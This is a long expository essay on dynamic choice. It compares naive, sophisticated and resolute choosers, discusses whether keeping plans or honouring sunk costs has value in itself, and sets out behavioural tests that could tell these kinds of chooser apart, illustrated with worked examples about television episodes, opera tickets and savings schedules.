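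A further problem is that the plan-valuing viewer would carry out more than one of the plans she could make. If she plans to watch two episodes, she will watch both, since after the first she values two episodes as planned at 15 and stopping early at 10. This doesn't matter before her break, because she then values two episodes as planned at 5 and one as planned at 13. But if she can make a new plan after the first episode, and counts following it as keeping a plan, she can plan to watch a second and get 15 instead of 13. The collapse argument therefore works only if she values keeping her original plan, and not just acting on whatever plan she has at the moment.

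The resolute viewer also needs a rule about which plan counts. But she chooses from all the plans in the tree, whereas the sophisticated viewer first eliminates any she wouldn't carry out. When the second episode is worth 15, the resolute viewer can still choose the plan to watch only one episode, which the sophisticated viewer has eliminated.

Resolute and sophisticated choosers may also differ in what they would give up to bind themselves. In DesRoches's example, a sophisticated Joe drinks a litre of water before he enters the cafeteria, which is uncomfortable but reduces his craving for cake. A resolute Joe takes the fruit without drinking the water.

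If keeping her plan is worth 3 and she is sure that two episodes will be worth only 12, the plan-valuing viewer won't pay for a timer that turns off the television after one episode. But suppose she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the second episode will be good enough to make two worth 15. Without the timer, planning to watch one episode is worth

0.9 × 13 + 0.1 × 2 = 11.9,

because on the tenth day she will watch both. With the timer she is certain to get 13, so she would pay up to 1.1 for it. A resolute viewer who trusts herself to stop would pay nothing. On nine days out of ten we would see no difference between them if nobody offered them a timer.

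### Does resoluteness pay?

On the second reading, the viewer needs some reason to act against her preference. Gauthier and McClennen both argue that people who can do this do better by their own standards.

Gauthier starts from Hume's story about two farmers. Each would benefit from the other's help with the harvest, but would benefit more from getting help without returning it. The farmer whose field is ready first would have no reason to return the favour afterwards, so his neighbour doesn't help him, and both harvest alone. Both would do better if the first farmer could sincerely promise to return the help.

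Gauthier concludes that we should judge ways of deliberating, and call an action rational if it follows from the best one. He proposes that someone who has given an assurance should ask whether acting on it will leave her worse off than if she had never given it. If not, she should act on it.

Gauthier's test also applies to resolutions. Without a resolution, the viewer would have reasoned as a sophisticated chooser and watched nothing. After the first episode, she still thinks watching one episode is better than watching none, so by this test she should keep her resolution and stop.

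Gauthier and McClennen accept that this approach has a strange result in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to keep the money, so by the afternoon you have no reason to. If you foresee this at midnight, it is hard to form the intention. They hold that it is rational to drink the toxin, because you did well to adopt the plan. A sophisticated chooser who values keeping plans would drink it only if keeping her plan mattered more to her than avoiding a day of illness, however large the payment.

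Thoma argues that Gauthier's defence fails for the viewer even if it works for the farmers. Each farmer's preferences stay the same, so we can use them to judge which way of deliberating serves him best. The viewer's preferences change. Beforehand, she ranks stopping after one episode highest, but after the first episode, her new preferences would be better served by a way of deliberating that let her plan to watch two and then do it. If her present preferences determine what is rational for her, Gauthier has given her no reason to stop.

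In 1997 Gauthier suggested that the viewer should look to her preferences about similar choices in the future. She may want a second episode today and still prefer that she stop after one tomorrow. Thoma replies that the viewer would then do best, by her present ranking, to give in today and resist temptation every other day. Gauthier needs her to treat similar choices alike, but taking the best means to her ends doesn't require that.

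McClennen's appeal to both selves faces a different problem. On Thoma's interpretation, he treats the viewer's selves at different times as partners who benefit from cooperating. If they are separate people, the later one never agreed to the arrangement. She is like a farmer who returns from a break to find that a neighbour has harvested the rest of his field unasked. It might be nice to return the favour, but the farmer never promised to. If the selves are the same person, she has changed her mind. When a neighbour no longer wants your help, you have no reason to force it on him because he wanted it last week. Thoma doubts that we can find a view in between, on which the later self counts the resolution as her own but her new preferences don't override the old ones.

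Thoma's argument assumes that acting rationally means serving one's present preferences over outcomes well. She thinks this assumption may be false, because a person's preferences can misrepresent her deeper desires. The viewer may have wanted to finish her work all along and lost sight of this after the first episode. If so, stopping serves her desires, and she needs no special argument for resoluteness. But sometimes the later preference is the better guide, as in an example Thoma mentions from Chrisoula Andreou, in which a woman resolves to give birth without an epidural and then asks for one during labour.

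If the viewer's deeper desires also change, the original problem comes back. Thoma sees one case in which an argument like Gauthier's could still help. The viewer's desires might leave open how to rank one episode against two, making either ranking reasonable at any time. If she switches between the rankings and foresees that she will, she may end up watching nothing, which is definitely worse by her own desires. A policy of sticking to one ranking would prevent this.

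These objections don't affect the plan-valuing viewer, who stops because she wants to. But the collapse argument doesn't give her a reason to value her plans, and whether plans deserve to be valued is a separate dispute. The resolute viewer on the second reading has a problem. If she says that keeping the plan matters more to her than the second episode, she becomes a sophisticated chooser. If she says it doesn't, she has to explain why she should keep it, and outside Thoma's special case she can't say that it serves her present ends.

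In her dissertation, *Advice for the Steady* (2017), Thoma argues that even the standard requirements of decision theory bind only those who want their choice dispositions to be stable over time and across situations. A viewer with that desire would have a reason to stop, but stability would then be one more thing she wanted from her choice.

### Judging a way of choosing by its success

Verbeek objects to defending resoluteness by its results. He discusses David Velleman's argument that this begs the question. Choosing between naive, sophisticated and resolute choice by asking which is most successful is itself a practical choice, so we already need to know how to choose rationally. Verbeek isn't fully convinced by this argument, because a pragmatist can answer that success is all we should ask for.

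He finds Velleman's comparison with belief stronger. A belief can be rational but false, or true but badly supported. Similarly, a rational way of choosing can turn out badly, and success doesn't prove that a way of choosing is rational. Velleman also points out that many principles succeed if we judge them by their own standards of success. For example, always cooperating does very well if success means making an effort to cooperate. The viewer has the same problem, since resolute choice succeeds by her earlier ranking and naive choice by her later one.

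Verbeek uses three examples to argue that the right way to choose depends on details that a list of preferences leaves out. A potential addict like Hammond's should be a sophisticated chooser, because he can't trust himself to stop.

The second example, from Gauthier, is about a boy called Mark who can't stand girls. He has noticed that slightly older boys become obsessed with them, and he could avoid this by going to an all-male military school that he would hate. Verbeek thinks Mark should be naive, stay at his present school and let his preferences change. This is awkward for McClennen, whose condition seems to tell Mark to ignore girls for good. At either age, Mark would presumably rather ignore the girls at his own school than go to the military one, so both of his selves would do better if he were resolute than if he were sophisticated.

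The third example is meant to favour resoluteness. An agent wants to minimise her largest possible regret. She can take lottery B at once, or turn it down and then choose between lotteries A and C. She has no idea which of three events will occur.

| Lottery | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Largest regret, all three available | Largest regret, only A and C available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | 8 | 8 |
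| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | 9 | Not available |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | 10 | 6 |

With all three lotteries available, A has the smallest maximum regret, but once the agent has turned down B, C looks better than A. Verbeek thinks she should be resolute and take A, because someone who cares about regret should still compare her options with B, which she could have had.

Verbeek warns against using this to redescribe the outcomes so that her preferences become stable. But if she keeps B in the comparison, her largest regret at the second choice is 8 with A and 10 with C, so she prefers A. A sophisticated chooser would predict this and would also turn down B and take A.

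## Can keeping a plan or honouring a sunk cost be valuable in itself?

The television viewer stopped after one episode because we gave her 3 points for keeping her plan. We didn't ask whether keeping a plan is worth any points once she would rather do something else. Philosophers have mostly debated this question by discussing sunk costs, which are past expenses that no present choice can recover. Economics textbooks teach that letting them influence a decision is a fallacy.

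### The ticket

In *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, Doody imagines that you paid $100 for an opera ticket two weeks ago. You can't return it or pass it on, and tonight you would rather stay at home. Suppose the opera is now worth $30 to you and an evening at home is worth $50.

| | Go to the opera | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| You paid $100 for the ticket | −$70 | −$50 |
| You found the ticket | $30 | $50 |

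Staying at home is better by $20 in both rows, because the $100 is gone whatever you do. Steele (1996) derives the standard verdict from the idea that the cost of an action is what you give up by taking it. Only costs you can still avoid should count, and those are all in the future. The cost of going to the opera tonight is an evening at home.

Many people would go anyway. According to Doody, you honour a sunk cost if you go but would have stayed at home had you not sunk it, all else being equal. He notes that this seems to violate separability, since the rest of the buyer's decision tree is the same as the choice facing someone who found the ticket.

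The standard verdict does let you use the past as evidence. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, someone deciding whether to become a doctor can reasonably consider how far she has already come, because this helps predict whether she will finish. Baliga and Ely, in *Mnemonomics*, treat sunk costs as a memory aid. If you have forgotten why you started a project, the amount you spent on it suggests you once expected it to do well. In both cases the past helps you predict success without making success more valuable.

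Redescribing the outcomes easily makes the opera-goer consistent. Kauppinen (2020), in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, describes someone who has a $120 ticket for one band and is then offered a free ticket for a better one. You can prefer the better band and still prefer "the worse band, using the ticket I bought" to "the better band, wasting it". Likewise, you should go to the opera if using your ticket is worth more than $20 to you. Kauppinen thinks going would still be irrational, but that consistency can't explain why. Like Broome with his justifiers, he asks whether the difference between the outcomes makes one of them better.

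### Self-discipline and symbols

Robert Nozick pointed out that a tendency to honour sunk costs can be useful. Suppose you want to go to the opera more often but know you will never feel like it on the night. If you hate wasting money, you can buy a ticket now and rely on your later self to use it. Someone who ignores sunk costs can't bind themselves this way. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) reports another of Nozick's points, that people who expect to finish what they start will be more careful about what they start.

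These are benefits of being a certain kind of person. If you stay at home tonight, you may find it harder to trust yourself next time, but that is a future effect, so the argument gives you no reason to go if you will never need to bind yourself again. Doody says Nozick's argument gives a reason to have a desire rather than pointing to something good about what you desire, and that Steele criticises it largely on this ground.

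Nozick also believed that actions can have symbolic utility, which is value that comes from what they stand for rather than what they cause. Going to the opera might stand for being someone who keeps commitments. It could do this even if nobody saw you and you never bought another ticket, but only if you had made a commitment. The past therefore matters because it affects what going stands for. However, going could also stand for being stubborn, and you would still have to decide whether the symbolic value was worth $20.

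### Redeeming a sacrifice

Kelly defends a more direct concern with the past in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). Suppose other people made sacrifices for a valuable project that they can no longer complete. You might finish it so that their efforts won't have been in vain. Kelly calls this redeeming their efforts.

*The sunk cost fallacy is actually not always a fallacy* (2020) explains how Kelly separates redeeming past sacrifices from using the past as evidence. He imagines an agent that already knows every consequence of its actions. It doesn't need the past to predict anything, but it still needs to know what people sacrificed before it can tell which actions would redeem those sacrifices.

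Kelly also sets aside people who use a ticket only to avoid regret or looking wasteful, because they care about present and future effects. The summary's reply is that you would regret wasting the ticket only if you already gave some weight to what you paid. That seems right, so regret can be a sign of caring about the past as well as an alternative to it.

Kelly thinks the past itself matters, together with what comes of it, so a sacrifice can be in vain even if nobody ever finds out. Kauppinen isolates this concern with the example of Jerry, a lawyer who has recovered from addiction. Jerry can work for a charity that helps immigrants or for one that helps inner-city youth, many of whom have problems with drugs or alcohol. He would do equally well and be equally happy in either job. Kauppinen thinks Jerry still has some reason to choose the youth charity, because his worst years would then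 have served a purpose. Kauppinen takes this to hold even if both jobs come with a pill that makes Jerry forget those years.

Nobody can change what happened to Jerry, but later events can change what is true of earlier ones. Kauppinen borrows an example from Arthur Danto. In 1618, even a perfect chronicler couldn't have known that the Thirty Years War was beginning, because that depended on what happened afterwards. In the same way, what you do now can determine whether your earlier work was part of an achievement. Portmore's *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice* discusses the view that redeeming your own sacrifices makes your life go better, beyond the value of what you were working for.

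This doesn't obviously help the opera-goer. Kauppinen says that a past investment is sunk if and only if nothing you can do now or later will make a noteworthy difference to its value for you. Sitting through an opera you don't want to see won't turn the $100 into a good investment. In *Sunk Costs* (2004), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, the standard example of the fallacy is the Red Sox baseball team, which kept playing Tony Clark long after he had shown he wouldn't justify his $5 million salary. Playing him could redeem the salary only if he started playing well.

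Kelly gives defenders of the standard verdict, that honouring sunk costs is irrational, a dilemma. On a broad definition, you honour a sunk cost whenever you are more likely to continue because you have invested something. This includes redeeming people's sacrifices, which isn't always irrational. On a narrow definition, continuing doesn't count if you have an independent preference for finishing what someone has started. But that excludes some of the standard examples, such as the argument that the United States should have stayed in Vietnam so that its soldiers wouldn't have died in vain. Kelly's dilemma shows that the textbook rule is too simple, but we still have to assess each project to know whether it is worth finishing.

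### A creditable story

Elizabeth Anderson describes a couple who have spent their lives building up a family restaurant. According to a comment on Callahan's *One Shouldn't Worry About Sunk Costs* (2013), they refuse to sell it to a big chain because selling would make their life story one of successful sell-outs. They care about what their lives have actually amounted to. Doody also thinks that people honour sunk costs for the sake of a story, but he doesn't think the story has to be true.

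He says you have suffered "diachronic misfortune" if you end up with something you consider worse than what you could have had by choosing differently earlier. If you had never bought the opera ticket, you could have spent the evening at home and kept the $100. If you stay at home now, it is obvious that buying the ticket didn't work out, but if you go, you can act as though you had wanted to go all along. In our table, going hides the misfortune but makes it worse, because you end up with −$70 instead of −$50.

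This explains why we feel no need to honour some sunk costs. Suppose the ticket office mistakenly gives you an opera ticket instead of a $100 note in your change. You have lost the same $100, but nobody would conclude that you wanted to see the opera, so you feel no pressure to go. Or suppose you rent an expensive raincoat for a camping trip and it never rains. Wearing it in the sun would only draw attention to the money you wasted.

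Doody also cites experiments in which people were more likely to honour sunk costs when they felt responsible for a bad initial decision. In other studies, the effect was much weaker when both participants and experimenters could see that investing more would be worse than never having started. He admits that most of the evidence has other possible explanations.

Doody thinks we want these stories because we rely on one another. People prefer partners who are predictable and successful, so we benefit from hiding our changes of mind and our lost bets. But he argues that we have come to want a creditable story for its own sake, even when nobody is watching, much as we enjoy sweet things that contain no sugar. So someone who goes to the opera needn't be thinking about their reputation.

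Even so, Doody's opera-goer wants a flattering story to be believable now, and doesn't value the past itself. If she could convincingly claim that the ticket was a gift, she could stay at home without embarrassment.

One objection is that Doody's opera-goer isn't really honouring a sunk cost. If unused tickets exploded, you would go to the opera to avoid being killed, and this wouldn't show that sunk costs matter. Doody replies that paying for a ticket isn't connected to explosions in the way it is connected to your story. Because you paid on purpose, staying at home reveals a misfortune. He adds, following Kelly, that if the definition is narrow enough to exclude his opera-goer, hardly anyone honours sunk costs in that sense.

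Doody explains the desire better than he explains how much weight it deserves. He says it is reasonable to act on the desire if nothing matters more, and he accepts that honouring sunk costs is irrational for someone who only wants to make as much money as possible. It may be fine to spoil an evening to avoid looking foolish, but probably not a career.

### Does a plan give you a reason?

Honouring a sunk cost isn't always a way of keeping a plan. You might have bought the ticket planning to go only if you felt like it, so staying at home when you don't feel like going follows your plan. Doody thinks you could still feel pressure to go. We therefore need to ask separately whether a plan can give you a reason to carry it out.

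Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons?*, argues that keeping a plan or honouring a sunk cost can't be valuable in itself. If an intention were a reason, you could create a reason to do anything just by deciding to do it, and that might even make it something you ought to do when there was no good case for it before. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping objection, which Michael Bratman had raised in his 1987 book on intention.

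If the viewer gets her 3 points for every plan she carries out, she can earn points all day by planning to scratch her nose and then scratching it. We could instead take away 3 points whenever she breaks a plan. She would still stop after one episode, since 10 is more than 12 − 3. But if she decides to do something pointless that is worth −2, she then gets −2 for doing it and −3 for not doing it, so her decision has made the pointless act the better option.

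Broome thinks intentions are subject to requirements of consistency instead. If you intend an end and believe some means is necessary, you are required to intend the means. This requirement doesn't give you a reason to take the means if the end isn't worth pursuing. Similarly, you must act on an intention unless you deliberately repudiate it, but you may repudiate it without a reason.

If Broome is right, we shouldn't count plan-keeping as part of the viewer's outcomes just because she made a plan. The requirement concerns how her attitudes fit together, and she loses nothing of value if she changes her mind and watches another episode. But then the requirement does little to protect her from temptation.

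Broome's requirement also does little to protect Abraham, in an example of Broome's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither option is better and they aren't equally good. Abraham can reasonably set out for the mountain and reasonably turn back when he gets there. But turning back is worse than never having set out, because he has already damaged his son's trust. Broome's requirement stops Abraham from drifting away from his decision but lets him repudiate it, so he can still end up with a worse outcome than he could have had.

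Bratman expects more stability from a rational agent. Doody draws on him to list advantages of following through on plans, such as resisting temptation, avoiding constant deliberation, and coordinating with other people and with our later selves. For Bratman, these are reasons to have habits that stop us from reopening a decision whenever we could. If the viewer has such a habit, she may never compare one episode with two.

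If something does make her reconsider, such as hearing that her office has closed for the day, having planned to stop doesn't make stopping any better. So on this view, stable planning matters for its effects. Bratman's view faces the same difficulty as Nozick's, because a habit can be good in general and still lead to a worse choice today. He can answer that checking every case for an exception would bring back the deliberation the habit was meant to avoid.

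Neither philosopher has shown that it is irrational to care about finishing what you planned. Someone might want to finish a list of books because she set herself the task in January. Her desire then gives her a reason to finish them, and the plan only determines which books will satisfy that desire. This may be enough for a Humean, who doesn't criticise single preferences, but not for someone who thinks that everyone has a reason to keep their plans, whatever they care about.

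### Pointless plans, harmful plans and other people's money

Suppose you decide to count the tiles on a station ceiling and get bored halfway through. You have no valuable project to redeem, so Kelly's argument doesn't apply. Broome lets you change your mind, and Bratman has no reason to object, since nothing depends on your finishing. You have a reason to go on only if you care about keeping plans as such and another ten minutes of boredom wouldn't be worse than giving up.

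In Kavka's toxin puzzle, carrying out the plan would harm you. Drinking the toxin would redeem nothing, because by then you already have the million dollars that the plan was meant to get you. Broome's requirement also allows you to repudiate the intention.

War is a harder case, because the earlier sacrifices were real and victory might redeem them. Kelly allows that it may be wrong to sacrifice many more lives to redeem those already lost. But he says this criticism concerns how much someone values redemption, not whether past losses may count at all.

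The amount matters a great deal. Suppose an army's next offensive will cost 500 lives and has a 10 per cent chance of winning the war, which would save 1,000 lives. Looking only ahead, the generals should stop, since they would be giving up 500 lives to save an average of 100. Now suppose that redeeming a past death is worth half as much as saving a life, and that L soldiers have already died. The offensive is worth launching if

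0.10 × (1,000 + 0.5 L) > 500,

which is true once L is more than 8,000. Every failed offensive increases L and so makes the next one look better. A government that valued redemption this much should be very reluctant to start a war, because it would find it harder to stop the worse the war went.

Most of the arguments also don't apply when someone else has paid. Suppose a friend bought you the opera ticket, and you never said you would go. You have no commitment that would test your self-discipline, no bad purchase to hide, and no intention to carry out or repudiate. Only Kelly's argument might still apply, because it is based on respect for other people and their projects. But if your friend bought the ticket so that you would have a pleasant evening, going unwillingly won't achieve that. You might go to spare your friend's feelings, but then you are concerned with a future effect.

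Sometimes other people also pay for the decision to continue. Baliga and Ely mention that Britain and France kept investing in the Concorde after it was known that the plane would be unprofitable. A minister who keeps such a project going to avoid embarrassment may be satisfying the desire that Doody describes. Even if that desire is reasonable, it doesn't justify making taxpayers pay to satisfy it.

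### Valuing continuity or making excuses

According to a passage from Kelly quoted on Marginal Revolution, Gilbert Harman observed that people often adopt new ends to make their past efforts look worthwhile. Someone who says they value continuity may therefore only be excusing a mistake, though there are some ways to tell.

Someone who really minds wasting a ticket should take this into account before buying one. Suppose the opera costs $100 and will be worth $260 to you if you feel like going on the night, or $30 if you don't, and both are equally likely. An evening at home is still worth $50. If you don't mind wasting tickets, buying one is worth

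−100 + 0.5 × 260 + 0.5 × 50 = 55,

so you should buy it. If wasting the ticket would be as bad for you as losing $30, you would go even when you didn't feel like it, because 30 is more than 50 − 30. Buying the ticket is then worth

−100 + 0.5 × 260 + 0.5 × 30 = 45,

so you should stay at home and keep your money. If you buy it as though waste didn't matter and then discover on the night that it matters a great deal, you are probably making an excuse.

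Another test is Kauppinen's pill, which would make you forget having paid for the ticket. If you only want to avoid feeling guilty, you should be happy to take the pill and stay at home. If you want to redeem a sacrifice, the pill won't help, because the sacrifice is still wasted even if you forget it.

Cases where abandoning a project would look better can also test whether someone values continuity. In Doody's example, someone buys an old house to renovate and resell, and prices fall soon afterwards. If the house had been a gift, they would finish the work before selling it. But because they paid for it, and finishing would bring the total cost above the sale price, they feel pressure to sell it as it is. Chip Heath's experiments found this pattern, in which past spending makes people give up too soon. Someone who values finishing things would have an extra reason to complete the renovation,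 whereas someone protecting a flattering story about themselves might sell.

These tests aren't conclusive, because people can come to care about a project by working on it. Kauppinen suggests that it might be reasonable to prefer hard-won happiness in a relationship to happiness that comes by luck with someone new, and nobody could have that preference before putting in the effort. But if the new value is real, it should also affect later decisions. For example, an opera-goer who has learned to hate wasting tickets should start buying fewer of them.

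## What would let behaviour tell the three choosers apart?

Someone who hates wasting tickets, and so buys fewer of them, lets the past affect her choices without being inconsistent. Habits can work the same way. If you lived well last year, an ordinary year may now feel like a poor one. So showing that the past affects someone's choices isn't enough to identify them as a naive, sophisticated or resolute chooser.

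### A habit without a change of mind

Suppose Nora has $63,000 to live on for three years and earns no interest. What matters to her each year is her spending minus half of what she spent the year before. If she spends c₁, c₂ and c₃ thousand dollars, her total utility is

ln c₁ + ln(c₂ − ½c₁) + ln(c₃ − ½c₂),

where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Her best plan is to spend 12, then 20, then 31.

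When the second year starts, she has 51 left. Maximising the last two terms gives

c₂ = 51/3 + c₁/4 = 17 + 3 = 20,

which is what she planned. The first term is now a fixed number, so dropping it can't change how she ranks her remaining options. But someone who began the second year with the same 51 and no habit would spend 17 and then 34. Nora's past affects what she does, but she never changes her mind.

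In *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Selden and Wei (2015) state the general condition, which they credit to Blackorby and colleagues. A person's tastes stay the same if, whatever she spent in the first period, her later utility ranks the remaining options in the same order as her original utility did. Her later utility can still depend on what she spent earlier. A present-biased person fails this condition because she reweights the same options when one becomes immediate.

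### What has to stay fixed

Nora's utility includes part of her history, but it specifies which part matters and how much, so we can find choices that don't fit it. More generally, three restrictions let us find choices that violate dynamic consistency.

One restriction is to describe the outcomes before we see the choices. If we decide that Nora's outcomes are spending schedules, we can then offer her three schedules two at a time. If her choices form a cycle, she is inconsistent, and we can't make them consistent by adding the schedule she turned down to each outcome. But our description may have missed something she reasonably cares about, as it did with Sen's polite guest when we recorded only the size of each slice. This restriction also isn't enough by itself, because we could decide in advance that every outcome includes the whole decision tree, and then nothing would be ruled out.

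We therefore also need the same outcomes to occur in different trees. Suppose Nora would choose 12, 20 and 31 if she had to settle all three years at once, but spends 12, 26 and 25 when she decides year by year. If a schedule counts as the same outcome in both trees, she has failed to get the schedule she ranked first. Treating them as the same means ignoring anything found in only one of the trees, such as her freedom to reconsider. Machina's mother would object, because she thinks a treat won by a coin toss is different from one given directly.

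Finally, we can limit which part of the past may matter. If only last year's spending counts, Nora must spend the same amount whenever her remaining money, remaining years and last year's spending are the same. A resolution she made in January can't lead her to spend less. This lets us detect a resolute chooser, whose choices depend on a plan that the theory treats as irrelevant. But if Nora values keeping her resolutions, we will have mistaken one of her ordinary concerns for resoluteness.

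### When foresight leaves no trace

Even with all three restrictions, naive and sophisticated choosers may spend their money in the same way. Suppose Omar has $60,000 to spend over three years and no habits, but is present-biased, giving the current year's utility full weight and each later year's half weight. The table shows what he spends each year, in thousands of dollars, if his utility from a year's spending is the logarithm or the square root of the amount spent.

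| Utility | Resolute | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 30, 15, 15 | 30, 20, 10 | 30, 20, 10 |
| Square root | 40, 10, 10 | 40, 16, 4 | 41.4, 14.9, 3.7 |

With logarithms, a naive Omar expects to divide his last 30 equally and then doesn't. A sophisticated Omar knows he will divide it 20 and 10, but this gives him no reason to save more or less in the first year. Someone whose tastes never change could spend the same amounts by maximising

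ln c₁ + ⅔ ln c₂ + ⅓ ln c₃.

Selden and Wei call such a plan "effectively consistent". They give two conditions on the first-year utility U₁ and the second-year utility U₂, each of which guarantees that the naive and sophisticated plans agree and that unchanging tastes could explain them. The logarithmic case satisfies this one:

U₁ = f₁(g(c₁)c₂, g(c₁)c₃) and U₂ = f₂(g(c₁)c₂, g(c₁)c₃).

Here first-year spending only scales the value of later spending. The best amount to spend in the first year doesn't depend on later prices or on how the agent will divide the rest, so foreseeing a change from f₁ to f₂ makes no difference to it. The other condition is

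U₁ = f(c₁) + g₁(c₂) + c₃ and U₂ = g₂(c₂) + c₃.

In this case a dollar in the third year is always worth the same amount. If the agent's taste for second-year spending changes, the agent offsets any change in that spending in the third year and keeps first-year spending the same.

Selden and Wei haven't shown that these are the only cases in which unchanging tastes could explain an inconsistent agent's spending. But they do show that with square-root utility, and others in the same family, a present-biased agent's naive and sophisticated plans differ, and no unchanging utility fits them at every set of prices.

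Selden and Wei also provide tests for spending data, building on work by Afriat and Varian. The tests compare what someone buys at different prices. If Omar buys schedule A when he could have afforded B, and later buys B when A would have been cheaper, no fixed ranking of schedules explains both purchases. The tests also check whether the data fit a utility of one of Selden and Wei's two forms.

Selden and Wei's test needs several rounds of choices made with the same preferences, so they suggest running it in a laboratory. Even then, it can't in general distinguish someone with changing tastes from someone who had the unchanging utility all along. Passing the test also doesn't prove that we have found the person's real utility, and one more observation could overturn the result.

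Savings can reveal more than spending. Suppose Omar keeps his savings in bonds that pay out at the start of the second or third year. If he is naive, he buys 15 of each, then sells 5 of the later ones when he wants to spend 20. If he is sophisticated, he buys 20 of the earlier bonds and 10 of the later ones at the start. Selden and Wei note that even a tiny trading cost would lead both to avoid any trade they could foresee. But someone with the unchanging utility also buys 20 and 10, so bonds don't distinguish that person from a sophisticated Omar.

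### Paying to remove an option

Suppose a bank offers to lock Omar's savings so that he can spend only equal amounts in the second and third years. If he is sophisticated and has logarithmic utility, he gains

½ ln(15 × 15) − ½ ln(20 × 10) ≈ 0.059,

which is worth about $1,740 of his $60,000. We can now separate four kinds of agent. The bond purchases in the table are what each would do if the bank didn't offer the lock.

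| Agent | Bonds for years 2 and 3 | Trades in year 2 | Pays for the lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 15 and 15 | Sells 5 of the later bonds | No |
| Sophisticated | 20 and 10 | None | Yes |
| Resolute | 15 and 15 | None | No |
| Unchanging taste for 30, 20, 10 | 20 and 10 | None | No |

Someone with an unchanging taste for 30, 15 and 15 would act just like the resolute Omar. We could tell them apart by seeing how each spends $30,000 at the start of the second year if they have made no plan for it. The resolute Omar would spend 20 and then 10, unless he also follows plans he would have made but didn't. The other person would still spend 15 each year.

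Omar may pay for the lock simply because he values not having the option, even if he would never change his mind, as with the contract in the earlier example of present bias. Paying for it therefore doesn't prove that he expects to change his mind, though it looks like good evidence.

To test this, suppose the bank already charges a penalty high enough to stop Omar from spending the savings early. A sophisticated Omar now has no reason to pay for a lock as well. If he dislikes merely having the option, he should still pay. We could also offer to remove an option he would never take, such as swapping his bonds for lottery tickets.

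A critic could reply that Omar dislikes an option only when he would take it, so his payments would match the sophisticated chooser's in every test. To exclude this, we have to stipulate that the value of an option's absence can't depend on whether he would have used the option. This substantively restricts what Omar may care about, but without it the critic has to posit a dislike that appears exactly when a sophisticated chooser would predict a change of mind.

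The test can also mislead in the other direction. Omar may know he would leave his savings alone but find it tiring to resist spending them. He would then pay for a lock despite the penalty, even if he has perfect foresight. If he refuses to pay, he may be resolute, or the lock may cost too much.

### Would you have chosen this directly?

Alex, the computer buyer, failed Ahmed's test because his choices led to something he wouldn't have chosen directly. In *What rationality is*, Ahmed (2020) calls the test's condition the strongest definition of rationality under which any irrational person could be talked out of their own preferences.

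Write C(S) for what the agent might choose directly from a set S, T* for all the outcomes that a tree T could lead to, and C*(T) for those the agent might reach by its own choices. The condition is then:

C*(T) must be part of C(T*).

In *Rational choice*, a guest at a party always takes the larger of two amounts of wine, but would choose one glass from none, one and two. The host offers her a glass and, if she accepts, offers another. She ends up with none or two, so she fails the test. If the host offers beforehand to limit her to one glass, she should agree. Ahmed proves that for any foresighted agent who fails the test, there is some tree in which the agent would rather be bound to an outcome than follow its own choices. This is a theoretical reason to look for payments for commitment.

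The condition also rules out some choices that involve no change of mind. Suppose you choose apples over bananas and apples over cherries, but take only bananas when all three are available. We can split the fruit into two bowls, one with apples and bananas and the other with apples and cherries. Whichever bowl you pick, you end up with an apple, though you would have chosen a banana if offered all three at once.

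But the condition permits many choices that standard theories forbid. Alex failed it because he would take only computer A from all three. If he would be happy with either A or B, he can keep his cycle of preferences and still meet the condition. However the shop divides the computers, one group contains B, and he would choose A or B from that group.

It is also weaker than Hammond's attainability condition. Suppose a committee would be equally happy to appoint any of three candidates, but always eliminates the alphabetically last one before choosing at random between the other two. It never appoints the eliminated candidate, though it might have if it had chosen directly from all three. Hammond's condition forbids this because the procedure affected which results were possible. Ahmed allows it because the committee always gets someone it wanted.

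All of this depends on using the same outcomes in different trees. The test also assumes separability, since C gives the same result for a choice wherever it appears. It therefore can't represent a resolute guest who stops at one glass because she planned to, but would take two if she faced the same choice without a plan.

Ahmed extends the condition to uncertainty and derives something close to Savage's sure-thing principle. An agent with the Allais preferences over money then fails the test in one of the two trees. Ahmed finds it odd that rationality would require this principle but not transitivity, which seems more obvious.

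### Which tree does the agent have in mind?

We can't tell whether someone abandoned a plan unless we know what they were planning for. Hill gives the example of an investor in a company that is testing a new drug. The drug has a one-third chance of regular performance, but she doesn't know how the remaining two-thirds divides between good and bad. Asset F pays $10 million if performance is regular or bad, and asset G pays the same if it is good or bad.

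As with the bets on Ellsberg's urn, she prefers G, whose chance of paying she knows, but switches to F if she learns that performance isn't bad. She seems to have reversed her preference just as a naive chooser would.

Hill argues that this follows only if she expected the company to report exactly whether performance was bad. She may have thought it could report nothing. If it did, she would still prefer G, so her original preference agrees with what she would want in one of the situations she was planning for.

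On this view, dynamic consistency still constrains the investor's preferences and beliefs. If she would prefer F after every report she thinks possible, she can't prefer G now. If she is certain that she will learn only whether performance is bad, she must be willing to combine any chance she allows for "bad" with any chance she allows for "regular, given not bad". She can't do this if she knows that the overall chance of regular performance is exactly one-third, because raising the chance of "bad" then also raises the chance of "regular, given not bad". Hill concludes that a dynamically consistent investor with her preferences must have a different tree in mind.

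This also affects another supposed sign of sophistication, refusing free information. If the investor foresees that a free report would make her switch to F, it seems by backward induction that she should refuse it. Hill replies that agreeing to receive information can change what she believes. He shows that a dynamically consistent investor would refuse the report only if she thought accepting it would make her lose other information she expected to receive. We could test this by making clear that the new report comes in addition to the others.

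However, this reply creates a problem like the one with redescription. If we may add an unspoken possibility to the agent's tree whenever she seems inconsistent, we can again excuse almost anything. So we need evidence about her tree other than the reversal itself.

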